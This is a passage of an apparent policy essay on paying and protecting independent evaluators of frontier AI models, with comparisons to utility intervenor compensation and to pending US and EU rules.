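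None of this would help a university researcher who tests public models without a licence. The bill does protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, except where a verifier's wilful misconduct caused deaths or serious injuries. But this mainly protects them from lawsuits by victims, and an independent tester has more to fear from the developer, which can close her account or sue her for breaking its terms of use.

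In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and a test for bias or deception may not count as security research. A law could go further and stop developers from banning or suing researchers who test public models in good faith, avoid taking other users' data and report dangerous findings privately first. Criminals would also claim to be researchers, so requiring testers to register in advance would help.

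This kind of protection matters less at the IETF. Gurshabad Grover could criticise Verisign's proposal for months because he was working from a published draft, and Verisign could not cut off his access to it.

### Paying for useful work afterwards

The California Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to pay the costs of outside groups that improved the commission's decisions. This practice, known as intervenor compensation, became part of state law in 1984 and covers cases on electricity, gas, water and telephones. ICANN, Codex and the IETF have no such arrangement.

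A group that wants payment has to give notice near the start of a case. It then takes part, sometimes for several years, and has 60 days after the case ends to claim for its staff, lawyers and experts. It must show that taking part without payment would cause significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to a decision. A judge employed by the commission checks the claim and may cut it if the work duplicated someone else's or took too long. Under California's *Public Utilities Code § 1807*, the utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers within a year.

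The sums claimed can be large. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists a claim of $3.09 million from The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group. It also lists claims made in a single case by two groups on opposite sides of the argument over nuclear power. Californians for Green Nuclear Power asked for about $52,000, and the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility asked for about $382,000. Groups therefore don't need to agree with each other to apply, although the commission may reject or reduce a claim.

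Payment is very slow. The California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code* normally gives the California Public Utilities Commission 75 days to decide a claim, but between 2008 and 2012 the commission met that deadline only 6% of the time. A July 2026 list from the commission shows five undecided claims from the Green Power Institute, worth about $841,000 in total. The newest was more than 16 months old. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% interest while they wait, so they can lose money even if they are paid in full.

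The delays favour groups with savings. One regular participant told Westbrook and colleagues that a newly hired lawyer brings in no money for about two and a half years. The same few organisations tend to return, which helps retention but leaves less room for newcomers.

Paying by the hour also gives claimants a reason to overstate their hours. One felt tempted to do so because reviewers seemed to cut hours arbitrarily. But the California State Auditor (2013) found that the commission had generally followed the law when awarding money, despite administrative weaknesses.

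The best-known dispute was about payment for work that led to no final decision. In 2011 AT&T withdrew its plan to buy T-Mobile before the commission had ruled on it, but the commission still paid the groups that had taken part. AT&T sued, and a court decided that the groups could be paid for contributions to earlier rulings in the case, but not automatically for everything they had done. The commission then awarded nearly the same amounts again. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018, Justia), the court objected a second time to the commission's "awarding every penny" claimed.

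Illinois made its test too strict. Until 2026, groups there qualified for payment only if the regulator adopted one of their important recommendations, which discouraged them from raising new or unpopular points. The state's fund held more than $6 million at the end of 2025, but the state had approved only seven requests that year, for about $469,000. Illinois now pays unless the regulator finds that a group's participation was immaterial.

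For AI, this kind of payment would suit researchers who test public models uninvited. If a university team found a way around a developer's safeguards and the developer fixed the problem, an independent board could use levy money to cover the team's costs. The board should also pay for careful work that finds nothing wrong, or researchers will have a reason to make their results sound alarming.

Groups can't pay for computing they need now with money that arrives 16 months later. Michigan pays up to 85% of a grant as the group spends it and holds back the rest until the board approves a final report. In Illinois, an outside administrator recommends what to pay, and the recommendation takes effect automatically if the regulator misses its deadline. An AI fund could use both rules. But faster payment might not be enough to attract applicants. Maine used to pay only at the end of a case, and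 nobody applied. It now offers money from the start, but so far only one group has used it.

### What current bills and laws provide

No federal law yet requires developers to let outsiders examine their models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Three proposals deal with frontier models in detail:

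- **FRONTIER.** Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- **MONITOR.** Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December.
- **SAFE AI.** Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline in November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), followed by a discussion draft.

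Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The table also includes the rules already in force in California and the EU, and a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal or law | Who evaluates | Who pays | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The developer | The developer, by legal duty |
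| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Unclear | Unclear, but a model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI | Government staff inside the companies | The government | The developer, by legal duty |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone the developer chooses | Up to the developer | The developer, voluntarily |
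| EU AI Act | The AI Office and experts it hires | The EU | The developer, if the AI Office demands it |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. The bill's evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the models it was written for could be well out of date.

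FRONTIER does more to build a profession of outside examiners, but it relies on the developer to hire them. An auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the results, yet the developer could still choose a different auditor the next year. The bill's registration fee wouldn't solve this, because it would cover only the cost of running the register.

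Anthropic's draft is weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

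California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to let any in. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. But Hashim and colleagues say none of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still experiment with a levy or a right of access.

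The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which could produce results much sooner than a bill. But if the developers choose and pay the auditors, the arrangement will have the same weakness as FRONTIER.

### Would paid critics become tame?

Private verifiers might go easy on AI companies that could stop paying them. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that lost one client could lose a fifth of its possible market. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. Competition could improve verifiers' work, but it could also let developers choose the most lenient one.

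FRONTIER has one good safeguard against this. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

Michigan's experience suggests that groups can keep criticizing a company that is required to fund them if it can't choose which groups get the money. When DTE Electric asked to raise household rates by 13.9%, two groups that received levy money opposed it, and the final increase was 6.38%. Westbrook and colleagues credit the groups with the reduction, though other parties may have contributed. The Environmental Defense Fund, which co-published their report, helps communities take part in such cases, so it isn't neutral. Michigan's grant board lists the full estimated saving of $19.6 million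 beside each group's grant, so adding up the figures would count it twice.

### Are government institutes enough?

There is a good argument for relying on government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. Officials can also handle classified information, and developers cannot switch to another tester. However, the institute warns that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every new model.

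Governments can also change their minds. The June draft would have ended CAISI's powers after three years. The public may not learn much from official testing either. Under the July FRONTIER text, assessment reports held by the regulator would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so people would see only the developer's redacted version.

Michigan's levy gives about $1.9 million a year to the state attorney general's consumer advocates and slightly more to outside groups. Most American states have an official consumer advocate of some kind, but these offices can be short of staff and may not know how a decision would affect particular communities. AI evaluators outside government could similarly look at harms that an institute focused on national security had no time for, and could criticise the institute's methods.

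### Whom do unelected groups represent?

An evaluator can report, without anyone's vote, that a model can break into a bank's computers. Other researchers can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on whom the evaluator represents.

FRONTIER defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it relies on private verifiers to judge whether developers have met that standard. People could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much danger to accept in return for better medicines. An unelected verifier, especially one that the developer pays, shouldn't settle that question alone. Elected officials should set the limit on risk, and verifiers should check whether a model is within it.

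Outside groups can still make sure that officials hear from people they might overlook, but paying these groups doesn't guarantee it. One interviewee told Westbrook and colleagues that very poor customers who were about to have their utilities cut off often had nobody speaking for them, even where compensation was available. An AI fund could easily have the same problem, because established safety groups know how to apply for funding, while someone turned down for a job by an AI system probably doesn't. Reserving part of the money for first-time applicants, and helping them apply, would at least give other groups a chance.
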